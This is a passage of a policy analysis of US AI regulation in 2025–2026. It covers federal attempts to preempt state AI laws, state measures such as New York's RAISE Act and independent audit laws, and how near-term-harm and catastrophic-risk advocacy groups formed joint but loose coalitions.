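Congress considered a ban on state AI laws again in late 2025, this time in a defence spending bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes a letter opposing the ban from parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and others. Congress left the ban out, but in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

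In 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that would also restrict state regulation. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, Demand Progress organised another letter in response, and its signatories included the Service Employees International Union and Public Citizen. This was at least the fourth large alliance that Demand Progress had assembled.

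Meanwhile, states continued to pass laws about advanced AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law. The version they had passed was stricter than California's in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, protected contractors as well as employees, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

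States also returned to independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent auditors of AI systems or models.

Both communities had wanted independent audits for years, but the adoption of audits does not show that the two campaigned together. Near-term researchers will gain little if auditors in California or Illinois mostly test whether AI models can help users with biological weapons.

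### Other causes

A threat from Congress is enough to explain the largest alliance. Demand Progress and its allies responded within five days of the committee vote. They didn't need a theory of cooperation to see that the ban would block laws they cared about. The footnotes to their letter cite news reports and state attorneys general, but no bridging proposals.

This also helps explain why the communities united in 2025 after failing to in 2024. In 2024 some of the same companies opposed both the catastrophe bill and the discrimination bill, but one community could still win while the other lost. Under the federal ban, both would lose.

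Labour and child-safety groups also brought the two sides into contact. Counting affiliates, only Encode, the Economic Security Project and SEIU California are listed as supporters in the committee's analyses of both SB 1047 and SB 53 and also appear on the May 2025 letter. None is a typical member of either research community. A union can support both audits of powerful models and rules on automated hiring because AI affects its members in several ways. It also brings resources that researchers lack, including what Sabatier and Weible call "mobilizable troops", people who will attend demonstrations or phone legislators.

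Child-safety groups are less firmly part of this alliance. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee, and was its only funder as of April 2026. Campaigners concerned about children can therefore ally with an AI company as well as with its critics.

Funders may have encouraged cooperation too. In a California Senate press release about SB 53, Mike Kubzansky, head of the Omidyar Network, says the bill "democratizes AI". Omidyar was one of ten philanthropies that promised money in 2023 for work on present harms, so a funder of near-term work did support a law about catastrophic risk. But praise after the vote doesn't show that Omidyar persuaded anyone it funded to join the campaign. Grant agreements from before 2025 would be better evidence.

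As AI systems became more capable, some distant risks became current. In June 2026, according to Bailey, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which could find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting. The federal government then ordered the company to cut off foreign users, and OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the advocacy coalition framework, such events count as shocks that can change political agendas without changing anyone's basic values. Someone who cares only about present harms can now worry about an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital. The June events came too late to prompt the campaigns of 2024 and 2025, but earlier advances in AI could have had a similar effect.

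The bridging proposals all came out before these alliances formed, so they could have influenced them. They also described a pattern that later appeared, in which organisations cooperated on particular measures without settling their disagreement about the future. But there is little other evidence of influence. The academics may have acknowledged that they disagreed about risks because they had read Stix and Maas, or simply because they were trying to write something that dozens of people would sign.

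Interviews with staff at Encode, DAIR, TechEquity and Demand Progress could provide a better answer. A researcher could ask them when they first considered working with the other side, who persuaded them and whether they had read any of the proposals. Emails and early drafts would be more reliable than memories, because people who now work together may exaggerate how long they have wanted to.

### Joint letters and lasting alliances

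Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) write in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* that coalitions of convenience, whose members have different policy beliefs, are likely to be short-lived. They studied organisations involved in climate policy in nine countries. The closer a country's institutions came to simple majority rule, the more its organisations coordinated with others that shared their beliefs. In countries where major decisions required broader consent, organisations more often worked with others that disagreed with them.

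Satoh and colleagues point out that the United States doesn't fit neatly into either group because its states have so much power. The federal system may have helped the two AI communities cooperate by giving them state laws to defend together.

The campaign against federal bans has already lasted longer than one would expect from a single joint letter. But signing a letter takes little effort, and Demand Progress revived the alliance each time Congress threatened a similar ban. This is coordination by Sabatier and Weible's standard, but the letters alone don't show that the groups share a plan for what should replace the bans.

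The lists of supporters also suggest that cooperation weakens when a bill has to specify harms. Only about nine organisations that signed the May 2025 letter, counting affiliates, also registered support for SB 53, including Encode, TechEquity and Common Sense Media. Hardly any of the civil rights groups that had defended California's power to pass AI laws registered support for this one. Some may not lobby in California, so the figure is a rough guide.

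These results fit a single pro-regulation coalition with two branches better than two wholly separate coalitions. The branches cooperated most when Congress threatened regulation itself, and argued more about SB 1047 and the European code, which singled out particular harms. SB 53 is a partial exception, because several privacy and labour groups supported it even though it concentrates on catastrophic risk.

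The field is also too young for its alliances to be settled. *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) discusses how new policy areas begin with vague, changeable beliefs and only later develop stable coalitions. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) described people worried about existential risk as an interest group that had appeared in Washington since 2019 and was relatively new to policy in general. This group could still form lasting ties with civil rights groups, or decide that it has more in common with national security officials.

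A better sign of a lasting alliance would be organisations spending money and staff time on policies the other community wanted more. Long-term organisations would support a discrimination bill like AB 2930, and near-term organisations would support audits of dangerous capabilities.

Congress could also test the alliance by offering mandatory audits for catastrophic risk in exchange for a ban on state AI laws. Some long-term organisations might accept, because a national audit could cover every leading developer in the country. Near-term organisations would lose state protections against discrimination and get little in return, and nothing in the joint letters would oblige the long-term organisations to refuse the deal.
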